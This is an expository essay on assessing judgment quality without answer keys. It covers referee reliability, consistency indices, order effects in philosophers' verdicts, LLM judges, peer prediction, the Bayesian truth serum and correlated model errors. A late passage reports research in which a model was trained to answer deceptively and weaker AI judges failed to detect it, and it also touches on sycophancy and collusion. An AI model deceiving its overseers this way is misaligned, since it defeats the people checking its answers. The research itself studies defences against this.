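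The link between fluency and quality matters just as much. If good reasoners usually write well, so that quality and fluency correlate at 0.6, the original graders' scores correlate with quality at 0.69 and with each other at 0.79. If fluent text then becomes easy to produce and this removes that correlation, the scores' correlation with quality drops to 0.30, while the correlation between graders drops only to 0.73. Agreement between graders is therefore little help in detecting that their scores have lost most of their value.

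The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real weights. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point with a simpler example, in which two committees accept papers based on how many references they contain. The committees would agree, but "Consistency does not imply correctness." Their own analysis has the same problem. They divide each NeurIPS score, after correcting for the reviewer's harshness, into roughly equal "objective" and "subjective" parts. The objective part is whatever reviewers have in common, so it would include a shared liking for fashionable topics or confident prose. The same problem affects "quality" in the ICLR simulations and the finding in *APRES* (2026) that committees of AI reviewers can be more consistent than human ones.

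### Is disagreement a defect?

Low agreement between referees may be harmless. Lee argues that much of their disagreement may be reasonable. An editor may choose one referee for statistics and another for theory, and has no reason to expect them to give the same score. Two referees can also both value originality but disagree about what makes a paper original. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made a similar point about scientists who agree that a theory should be accurate. In one study that Lee cites, covering more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, two referees of the same paper rarely made the same criticisms and mostly wrote about different things.

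*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) similarly attributes low agreement mostly to the many sides of a grant proposal, not to incompetent reviewers. It also notes that disagreement between experts limits how closely any other grader can match them. With a reliability of 0.34, even a perfect measure of what referees have in common would correlate with one referee's ratings at only √0.34, or about 0.58.

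If referees disagree mainly because they give different weight to different criteria, they should agree much better when everyone scores the same criterion. The evidence that Lee collects points the other way:

| Where referees gave ratings | Criterion | Reliability of one referee |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council | Originality | 0.17 |
| Australian Research Council | Methodology | 0.15 |
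| Educational psychology | Significance | 0.12 |
| Educational psychology | Research design | 0.23 |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | Importance of contribution | 0.28 |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | Design and analysis | 0.19 |

Theoretical physics offers a cleaner test because its referees are more likely than those in most sciences to understand the whole paper. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* reports only slightly more agreement on rigour (0.40) than on significance (0.39) or originality (0.36), even though rigour seems to leave less room for taste than significance does.

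Lee can reply that referees interpret even a single criterion differently, and that she expected low figures like these. That may be true, but any amount of disagreement would fit this defence, which makes it hard to refute. Lee herself says that someone still needs to work out how much of the disagreement is reasonable.

The NeurIPS organisers showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had split, and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some of the splits concerned the value of a contribution, which fits Lee's account. But in others one committee had overlooked an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had found,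 and a difference in perspective doesn't explain an oversight like that.

Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat*, defends peer review on different grounds. He argues that critics put too much weight on agreement, and that peer review is effective at finding mistakes. Low agreement is compatible with this. Suppose 20 of 100 manuscripts contain a fatal error, and two referees catch every error but toss coins over the other 80 papers. They agree on the 20 bad papers and, on average, on 40 of the rest, or 60 in all. Each accepts 40 papers on average, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17, the average that Bornmann and his colleagues found. However, referees who caught no errors but had slightly similar tastes could produce the same figure, so we can't conclude from kappa that Wray is right.

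Other evidence gives him partial support. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 experimental studies and concluded that peer review is more dependable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. The NeurIPS results fit this. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special prominence, and only three papers were on both lists. Among the papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to how often other researchers later cited them. Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced to other outlets, higher scores did go with more citations. (Accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which makes any relation harder to detect, and citations measure influence more than soundness.)

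Lee and Wray are right that low agreement doesn't prove that referees are bad at their job, but it's still a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single verdict. In an older study of American science funding that Lee describes, a fresh panel would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. An applicant whose funding depends on the "luck of the reviewer draw" gains little from knowing that each possible reviewer had a reasonable point of view.

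### A good case for a conclusion one rejects

Two historians may give Ruth's essay different marks because one of them thinks nobody could have prevented the war. That disagreement is about 1914 and may have nothing to do with how well she argues. In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) want evaluators of literary interpretation to judge the quality of a reading separately from whether they agree with it. Their example is a story by Karen Blixen in which the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader may connect this with her approaching death, and another may find it gently comic. Each can prefer one reading and still see that the text supports the other.

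Hershcovich and his co-authors propose that experts judge three things separately: whether the answer contains identifiable errors, such as invented evidence; how well it connects accurate evidence to its conclusion and deals with alternatives; and how plausible they find the conclusion. Experts may agree on the first two but differ on the third. Hershcovich and his co-authors say researchers still have to test whether experts can make these distinctions reliably.

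The history of philosophy gives some reason for doubt. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, examined the journal *Mind* under G. E. Moore, who edited it from 1921 to 1948 and was essentially its only reviewer. Idealists, who held that reality is ultimately mental, were still publishing in other British journals. But from 1926 until at least 1940, *Mind* printed only three full-length papers for one main form of idealism and none for the other. Katzav and Vaesen infer from the suddenness of the change that Moore had adopted a partisan policy. Their evidence is indirect. Moore may sincerely have thought that the idealists argued badly, though an editor who finds a conclusion absurd can easily come to think that the argument for it must be poor.

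Adding referees wouldn't have solved this if Moore had chosen philosophers who shared his commitments, since they would probably have agreed with him. Including referees who reject the paper's conclusion would be more informative. Praise for Ruth's argument from a historian who believes the war was unavoidable is better evidence of its quality than praise from someone who already agreed with her. Examiners could also record each marker's view before marking starts, then check whether the marks for argument simply follow it.

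## Can judges be tested by their own consistency?

A panel of like-minded historians can agree about Ruth's essay for bad reasons, so it would be useful to test each marker separately. One way is to give a marker the same essays twice and compare the two sets of marks.

In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a score for tests of this kind, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. It is the ratio of a judge's discrimination to the judge's inconsistency:

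index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the mean square between cases, which measures how far apart a judge's average marks for different essays are. Inconsistency is the mean square between repeats, which measures how far apart the judge's marks for the same essay are. Suppose two judges each grade three essays twice, out of ten:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
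|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Judge B | 8, 4 | 5, 7 | 3, 6 | 1.5 | 4.83 | 0.31 |

Judge A's average marks for the essays are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, which are 3, 0 and 3 points from her overall average of 5.5. The squares of these distances add up to 18, which doubles to 36 because each average comes from two marks. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of essays, gives a discrimination of 18. Each of her six marks is half a point from her average for that essay, so the squares of these distances add up to 1.5. Dividing by 3, because she regraded three essays, gives an inconsistency of 0.5. Her index is 18 / 0.5 = 36.

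Judge B's marks vary more between two readings of the same essay than between essays. Someone drawing marks at random from a bell curve would get an index of 0.31 or more about three times in four, but 36 or more only about once in 125. Judge B gave the first essay both an 8 and a 4, so at least one of those marks is wrong by two points or more, just as the doctors who gave two different estimates for the same patient must have been wrong at least once.

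Now suppose that Judge C marks only by length. The longest essay gets 8 and 9, the middle one 5 and 6, and the shortest 2 and 3. Her index is also 36. It would still be 36 if she gave her highest marks to the worst essay and her lowest to the best, because the formula uses only the size of the differences. Weiss and Shanteau held that a good judge will have a high index, but they recognised that a bad judge can have one too.

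The index also depends on how much the essays differ in quality. If Judge A graded three essays of similar quality twice each, she might give them 6 and 7, 5 and 6, and 4 and 5. Her two marks for each essay would still differ by one point, but her index would drop from 36 to 4. Comparing two judges' indexes is therefore fair only if they graded the same essays.

### Trying the index where the answers are known

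To see whether the index detects skill, researchers tried it in 2009 on two tasks with right answers. In one, 20 students added or multiplied pairs of numbers shown for only a few seconds. Each pair came up twice. The researchers ranked the students by the index and by the size of their errors, and the two rankings correlated at 0.46, or 0.50 without one student whose index was far above everyone else's. In the other task, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from different distances. The researchers calculated the index only from how far the ball rolled, without using the target's position or the direction of the putt, and it correlated at 0.68 with accuracy.

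These results are encouraging but imprecise. With only 12 golfers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. A simple consensus measure did better. Ranking the golfers by how close their putts came to the group's average distance gave a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, probably because they could all see the target, so long and short putts tended to balance out. When historians mark essays, there is no guarantee that their average is near the truth.

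Neither task included people who consistently apply the wrong standard, which is the failure that matters most for essays. All the golfers were aiming at the target that the researchers had chosen. Judge C is like a golfer who putts well towards the wrong target, and an experiment without any such golfers can't show how often the index would wrongly score them as skilled.

In fields without known answers, researchers have checked whether people with more training get a higher index. Ergonomists judging workers' risk of injury scored higher than ergonomics students, and trainees' scores in simulated air traffic control rose with practice. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, do at least as well as other people on tests of consistency. But comparing experts with novices assumes that we already know who the experts are, which is what we wanted to use the index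 to find out.

Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' index scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. The qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

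Pauley and colleagues suspected that participants were remembering their earlier ratings. Someone who remembers writing "7" can write it again without reassessing the risk, and will look more consistent than they are. In a second study, with qualified pilots only, the researchers added a task to make people rely less on memory, and this time the index correlated with flight experience. This supports their explanation, but the two studies tested different people, so we can't be sure that memory made the difference. Flight hours are also an imperfect measure of skill at judging weather.

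### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Memory is an even bigger problem with philosophers, who will recognise a moral dilemma they answered ten minutes ago. Experimenters can avoid this by randomly dividing philosophers into groups and giving each group the same cases in a different order. If the order shouldn't matter but the groups' verdicts differ, some philosophers must be responding to something irrelevant.

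Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which philosophers saw variants of the trolley problem changed their judgments. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. When philosophers saw Switch first, 54% rated the two actions as morally equivalent. When they saw Push first, 73% did. The shift was about as large among other academics, from 55% to 71%. Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics were no more consistent, at 50% and 75%.

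The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' general principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Later in the questionnaire, 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. If this result is right, some of them were adjusting their principles to fit verdicts that the order had influenced, which would make their views look coherent without making them better founded.

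The researchers then looked for conditions that would make the effect smaller. For a 2015 paper, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. They told half the participants to think about different versions and descriptions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the order influenced them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion about them. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two actions as equivalent was 26% with one order and 56% with the other. Among the other philosophers it was 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

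Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", but the outcomes were the same. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read the "saved" version, and 79% when they read the "die" version. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

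### In defence of the philosophers

Critics have questioned whether the order of the cases is irrelevant. A philosopher who reads Push first might notice an objection to using people as a means, and then learn that it also counts against flipping the switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think that specialists are unlikely to learn much about such familiar cases during a short questionnaire. The question about double effect is a better test, because by then both groups had read both cases and had the same information. But the second study failed to reproduce the original result on this question. In 2015, 59% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, as did 62% of those who had seen it second. The two questionnaires differed in several ways, so the original result could still be real, but it's weaker evidence than it seemed in 2012.

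Those percentages come from the first disaster scenario each person saw, so learning from an earlier case can't explain the effect of wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also argue against the explanation that some people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the safe option more attractive. They say this reading should have influenced the second scenario just as much, but people's choices moved closer to an even split once they had seen a similar case with the opposite wording.

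In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, the philosopher Regina Rini responded to the 2012 study by asking why moral philosophers, who have taught the trolley problem for years, didn't just repeat their usual answers. The order of the questions couldn't have affected those. She suggests that some participants weren't experts, weren't paying attention, or had never reached a view and picked an answer because the questionnaire required one. In a separate survey of philosophers, only 47.9% chose outright to flip the switch or not to flip it. The rest gave other answers, such as leaning towards one option.

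None of these explanations would discredit the verdicts that philosophers rely on. Philosophers are supposed to build theories on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident, stable and made with care. Rini accepts that it would be a problem if philosophers were confident in unstable verdicts. But in an earlier experiment with non-philosophers, the order of the cases had less influence on judgments people felt confident about, so people may be able to tell which of their intuitions to distrust.

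The 2015 study weakens this defence, because philosophers who claimed a stable opinion were no less affected. However, they may have been reluctant to admit that their professional opinions were unstable, and the tests on these smaller groups could have missed a moderate advantage. Rini proposed testing this more directly by questioning the same philosophers at two times, letting them answer "not sure", and recording their confidence.

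She also stresses that the 2012 effects seem to have involved only a minority of philosophers. However, the difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people affected. If Push-first made 30% of philosophers more likely to rate the actions as equivalent and 11% less likely, the groups would differ by only 19 percentage points, even though the order had influenced 41% of them.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found some evidence that philosophers do have an advantage. They tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. This difference in wording had no significant effect on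 the philosophers, though the wording of a disease scenario did.

The evidence for this advantage is weak. Across all five scenarios, the effect was not significantly smaller for philosophers than for laypeople. Wiegmann also acknowledged in a discussion of the results that the laypeople's effect in the shark scenario would no longer be significant after correcting for testing several scenarios, but he expected a new study to find it again. Even if it does, nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist, as Horvath and Wiegmann point out.

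Philosophical expertise may be several skills rather than one. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, argue that some philosophers are better at particular ways of using intuitions, which protects them from particular mistakes, and not that philosophers simply have better intuitions. Judgments about what other people know, for example, can go wrong because we tend to assume that others share our information, whereas judgments about pushing someone in front of a train seem to depend more on emotion. Someone could learn to correct for that assumption and still be misled by emotion. If so, testing their consistency on one kind of question would reveal little about their judgment on another.

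These experiments also measured verdicts most people gave within a minute or two, not the arguments philosophers develop over months. A philosopher whose first reaction depends on the order of the cases might correct it while writing a paper. But a doctorate in philosophy, or even a specialism in ethics, is not enough evidence that someone's verdicts are stable.

### What consistency can rule out

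A judge who always assessed the soundness of an argument correctly would give the same essay the same mark every time, but so could a judge who was assessing something else. A consistency test can therefore rule out a judge, but it can't show that a judge is assessing soundness. The gap between two marks for the same essay sets a minimum on the judge's error, as it did for Judge B, but repeating the test can't set a maximum.

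Inconsistency does not always disqualify a judge. Suppose Judge D responds only to the quality of the argument, but his marks typically miss by two points in either direction, at random. A single mark from him is unreliable, but the average of 16 independent marks for the same essay would typically miss by only half a point. Averaging Judge C's marks would just give a more precise measure of length. So an inconsistent judge may be more useful than a consistent one, provided that we can get enough independent judgments. These are hard to get from people, because they remember the essay.

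### Asking a language model a thousand times

A language model has no access to its earlier marks if each grading starts a new conversation, so researchers can give it the same essay a thousand times without the problem Pauley and colleagues faced with their pilots.

However, the people running the model can largely control how consistent it is. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely word, so its answers are nearly always identical. Its inconsistency then falls to zero, and the index has no finite value because it divides by inconsistency. The same would happen with a model that graded answers by their length.

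When a judge's marks are free to vary, they can differ a lot from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had three older models each judge the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the models' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where researchers usually want at least 0.8. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. The models were more consistent when they judged summaries, but not on every criterion. Two were very consistent about coherence, but all three were inconsistent about fluency.

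Averages over many answers are steadier than individual verdicts. For *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, researchers had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. A student who needs a mark for one essay benefits from averaging only if the examiner runs the judge on that essay many times.

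But a thousand runs with the same instruction can only show how much the model varies under that instruction. The model might call an essay sound every time it is asked "Is this argument sound?" and find a fatal flaw every time it is asked to look for one. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that answering questions about the judge itself requires either correct answers for comparison or varied wordings of the instruction. Other reliability figures depend partly on the material, as Judge A's index did when it fell from 36 to 4 with essays that were more alike. The paper criticises an earlier study for treating low reliability as a sign that a model lacked the basic ability to judge.

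Running 50 different phrasings 20 times each would therefore be more informative than running one phrasing a thousand times. Changing the essay itself, in ways that should or shouldn't affect its mark, would test the model further. But if a model marks by length under all 50 phrasings, its verdicts will be stable but wrong, so researchers also need evidence from outside the model. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, has two small models score each answer three times, and reports how often the three scores match separately from how well the scores agree with human ratings.

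## Can judgments be scored against other people's judgments?

Judge C, who marks by length, would pass any test of her own consistency. Without an answer key, the obvious way to catch her is to compare her marks with other people's. But if we simply rewarded markers for agreeing, they would start to guess what the others would say. Economists have developed a more careful approach called peer prediction, which scores a judgment by its statistical relation to other people's judgments instead of to a known answer.

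### Why not just pay for agreement?

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) presents a scoring system for people who rate products, papers or proposals. Its worked example is about products, but the same method applies to essays. Suppose half of all essays are sound and half are weak. A marker gets a good impression from a sound essay 85% of the time and from a weak one 45% of the time, which averages to 65% across all essays.

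Suppose one marker gets a bad impression of an essay. This makes it more likely that the essay is weak, but there is still a 54% chance that a second marker will get a good impression. If the exam board pays markers for matching each other, the first marker should call the essay good.

Under peer prediction, the board uses her report to work out how likely the second marker is to say "good". If she reports "bad", the board puts this at 54%, and if she reports "good", at 71%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the board gave to whatever the second marker then says, so scores closer to zero are better. She believes that the true chance is 54%, so she can expect:

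honest report of "bad": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report of "good": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

The logarithmic scoring rule is proper, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. If the first marker reports honestly, the board arrives at the probability she actually believes, so honesty is her best choice as long as the second marker is honest too. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither marker can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

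However, honest marking isn't the only equilibrium. If all the markers call every essay good without reading it, each of them scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. A marker who switched to "bad" would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to stop. Honest markers average −0.63, so the board would pay markers more for not reading the essays.

Miller and colleagues suggest making raters fund one another's rewards, so that they can't all profit from colluding. They also suggest waiting until the ratings are in before choosing whom to compare each rater with. These measures make collusion less attractive, but calling everything good would still be an equilibrium. The board also has to know figures like the 85% and 45%, and the markers have to accept them. A website with years of product ratings can estimate such figures, but nobody has comparable data for a one-off question about 1914.

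### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT published a method that doesn't require the organiser to know these figures. In his Bayesian truth serum, respondents answer a question and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. A respondent's score is

ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share) + α × Σ [actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)]

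The average is a geometric mean, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive number that sets the weight of the second part. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose 40% of historians say that the war was unavoidable, but historians had predicted, on average, that 25% would. In the first part of the score, "unavoidable" gets ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and "avoidable" gets ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

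This encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A historian who finds the case for inevitability convincing will expect more colleagues to share her view than her opponents would expect. She should therefore think the average prediction of how many share it is too low, so her real opinion has the best expected score. The proof assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and revise them by the laws of probability, that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions about everyone else, and that no single answer noticeably changes the totals.

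*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum to train a language model, repeats two warnings from Prelec. The advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when everybody already knows how opinion is divided, and when people give the same answer for different reasons. Both conditions are common in academic disputes. Philosophers can look up how their colleagues answer the trolley problem, and two philosophers who give the same answer may have incompatible reasons.

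### The surprisingly popular answer

The truth serum is meant to make people honest, but honest people can still be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same kind of predictions to choose an answer. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

When people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg and expected to be outvoted. Suppose 60% answer yes, but respondents predict, on average, that 75% will. "No" then gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 25%. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted, so it selects "no", the correct answer.

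To see why this should work, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two figures but not which case is real, so their predictions of the share who say yes will fall between them. The actual share will be lower than predicted if the true answer is no, and higher if it is yes. A majority vote would give "yes" in both cases.

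Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items where they recorded confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than voting weighted by confidence. The improvement over majority voting was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split and the rule had less chance to overturn the majority.

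In the art price judgments, the majority did worse than its average member. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge again for every voter. The new rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

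Prelec and colleagues recommend the rule for historical and legal disputes, but these experiments used questions with known answers. The rule also relies on people knowing how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory about an assassination, and everyone guesses that only 5% do. The theory is then surprisingly popular, so the rule would select it. Even when people predict well, the rule can find only the answer that best fits the evidence they have, as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge.

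### Forecasts that nobody can check

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) applied peer prediction to forecasts that nobody can check, such as how many lives a policy would save if a government adopted it. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into separate groups. They score each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should do best by working out the answer carefully too.

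Here too there are bad equilibria. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person who always does the work, and making sure the others know this. The others then have to do the work too, to match that person's number. This assumes that everyone who studies the question expects the others to reach the same answer, which historians of 1914 have no reason to expect.

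To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, choosing questions whose answers they could check within a month. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and the second for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). The third knew that accuracy would not affect their chance of a prize. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which accounted for people's stated uncertainty, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored by outcomes, at −0.51 against −0.61.

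So when the other forecasters are skilled, people try about as hard to match them as to match the truth. But the participants' best guess at what superforecasters would say about next month's oil price was probably just their own forecast. We therefore learn little from the experiment about what people do when they think the experts are wrong.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. The researchers could later check the forecasts of total deaths, which were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the real figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The ranking could still be right, but the forecasters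 had drawn on the same published models and news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders were effective.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward conformity. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds an important article in an uncommon language. If she expects the other team to miss it, she should leave it out of her forecast. They reply that in a large tournament somebody else will probably find it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This reply works for an article anyone could find, but not for an original argument nobody else is likely to think of. After the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters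 who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes also using reciprocal scoring to rate how insightful explanations are. This would bring the method closer to judging essays but make conformity a bigger problem, because an insight is often something other people have missed.

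### Scoring prose with a language model

The methods so far need answers that people can count or compare as numbers. Language models make it possible to apply peer prediction to prose, because they can estimate how probable one text is given another. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used this to score reviews of research papers:

score = ln P(reference review, given the candidate review) − ln P(reference review)

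If a candidate review and another review both complain about a missing control group, the model assigns the other review a higher probability given the candidate, and the candidate's score rises. The researchers first had GPT-4o rewrite all the reviews in a uniform style so that similar phrasing wouldn't count. In one version of the score, they also gave the model the paper's abstract so that reviewers got no credit for repeating it.

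They first compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The correlation was 0.43, or 0.48 with the abstract included, whereas for GPT-4o acting as an AI judge it was 0.54. They then altered reviews of 300 conference papers and measured how much the scores changed, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | Peer prediction with abstract |
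|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.41 |
| Substitute a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o reword it | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.07 |

The AI judge's scores changed more when sentences were missing, but it scored reviews by a model that had read only the abstract above those by people who had reviewed the paper. This is a clear case of imitated reasoning scoring higher than real reasoning, and peer prediction detected it.

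Xu and colleagues then used the method to compare language models with human reviewers. Several large models beat the average human, even when the scoring model had the paper's abstract. But when it also had a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the humans scored highest. The models had probably gained much of their advantage by repeating the authors' own points.

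Daniel's essay on 1914 could also do well this way, because its standard moves would be a good guide to what other essays say. If Ruth has an argument that nobody else has thought of, it would earn her no marks. An examiner could subtract the standard moves, as Xu and colleagues subtracted the authors' points, but would first have to know what those moves are.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a similar score to language models' answers to 37,079 questions in 85 fields, including philosophy and law. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The second model's score is the difference between the two estimates. If every model gave the same empty answer and the expert had learned to expect it, the expert would predict it with certainty both times, so every score would be zero.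 But an expert that hadn't learned this could still reward empty answers. With the exam board's figures, it would give each automatic "good" 0.09 and an honest report only about 0.02 on average.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. AI judges did worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was over 100.

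This is impressive, especially because the researchers used the correct answers only to check the results. But in the training experiment, the answers came from four copies of one model, and the one copy the researchers had told to deceive stood out against the three honest ones. Honest copies that all made the same mistake would be a different problem, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research.

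Training can also create agreement. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* describes a group of answers that had all converged on one option, although the model's predictions of those answers had not. The option was therefore more popular than predicted, so the truth serum gave the group high scores.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose the markers in the exam board example respond to polish, so that 85% of polished essays and 45% of plain ones strike them as good. None of the scores change. Honest markers still average −0.63, but the board learns which essays are polished. Suppose also that polish and soundness are unrelated, and that one additional marker judges only the argument. If she calls 65% of essays good, as the others do, she averages −0.66. The board would pay her less than her colleagues, although she is the only one judging the arguments, as it wants.

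Miller and colleagues saw a related danger on mixed panels, where an economist may sense how computer scientists will react to a proposal and adjust her report to take that into account. They suggest asking reviewers separately about everything they notice that might help predict another reviewer's report. Here, markers would give one mark for polish and another for soundness, but this would help only if they can judge the two separately.

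Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of test results and 60% in another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models shared more errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions.

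Peer prediction would have trouble identifying that model. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes other people will make, so a correct answer can help predict wrong ones. This is plausible for a written answer that discusses the tempting mistake. But when the answer is only a choice between options, the best predictor of a popular wrong answer is usually that same wrong answer.

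Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 53% for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2. A forecaster scored on how closely it matches another model's median could therefore do very well while making the same mistakes as that model.

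*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes giving less weight to models that share a base model, instructions or documents, so that a group of them counts as roughly one vote. This could stop several copies of one model from outvoting an independent one, but it can't supply an independent judgment if there isn't one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which needs some reference reviews that contain original human judgments. They warn that if every reference review came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly receive the highest score.

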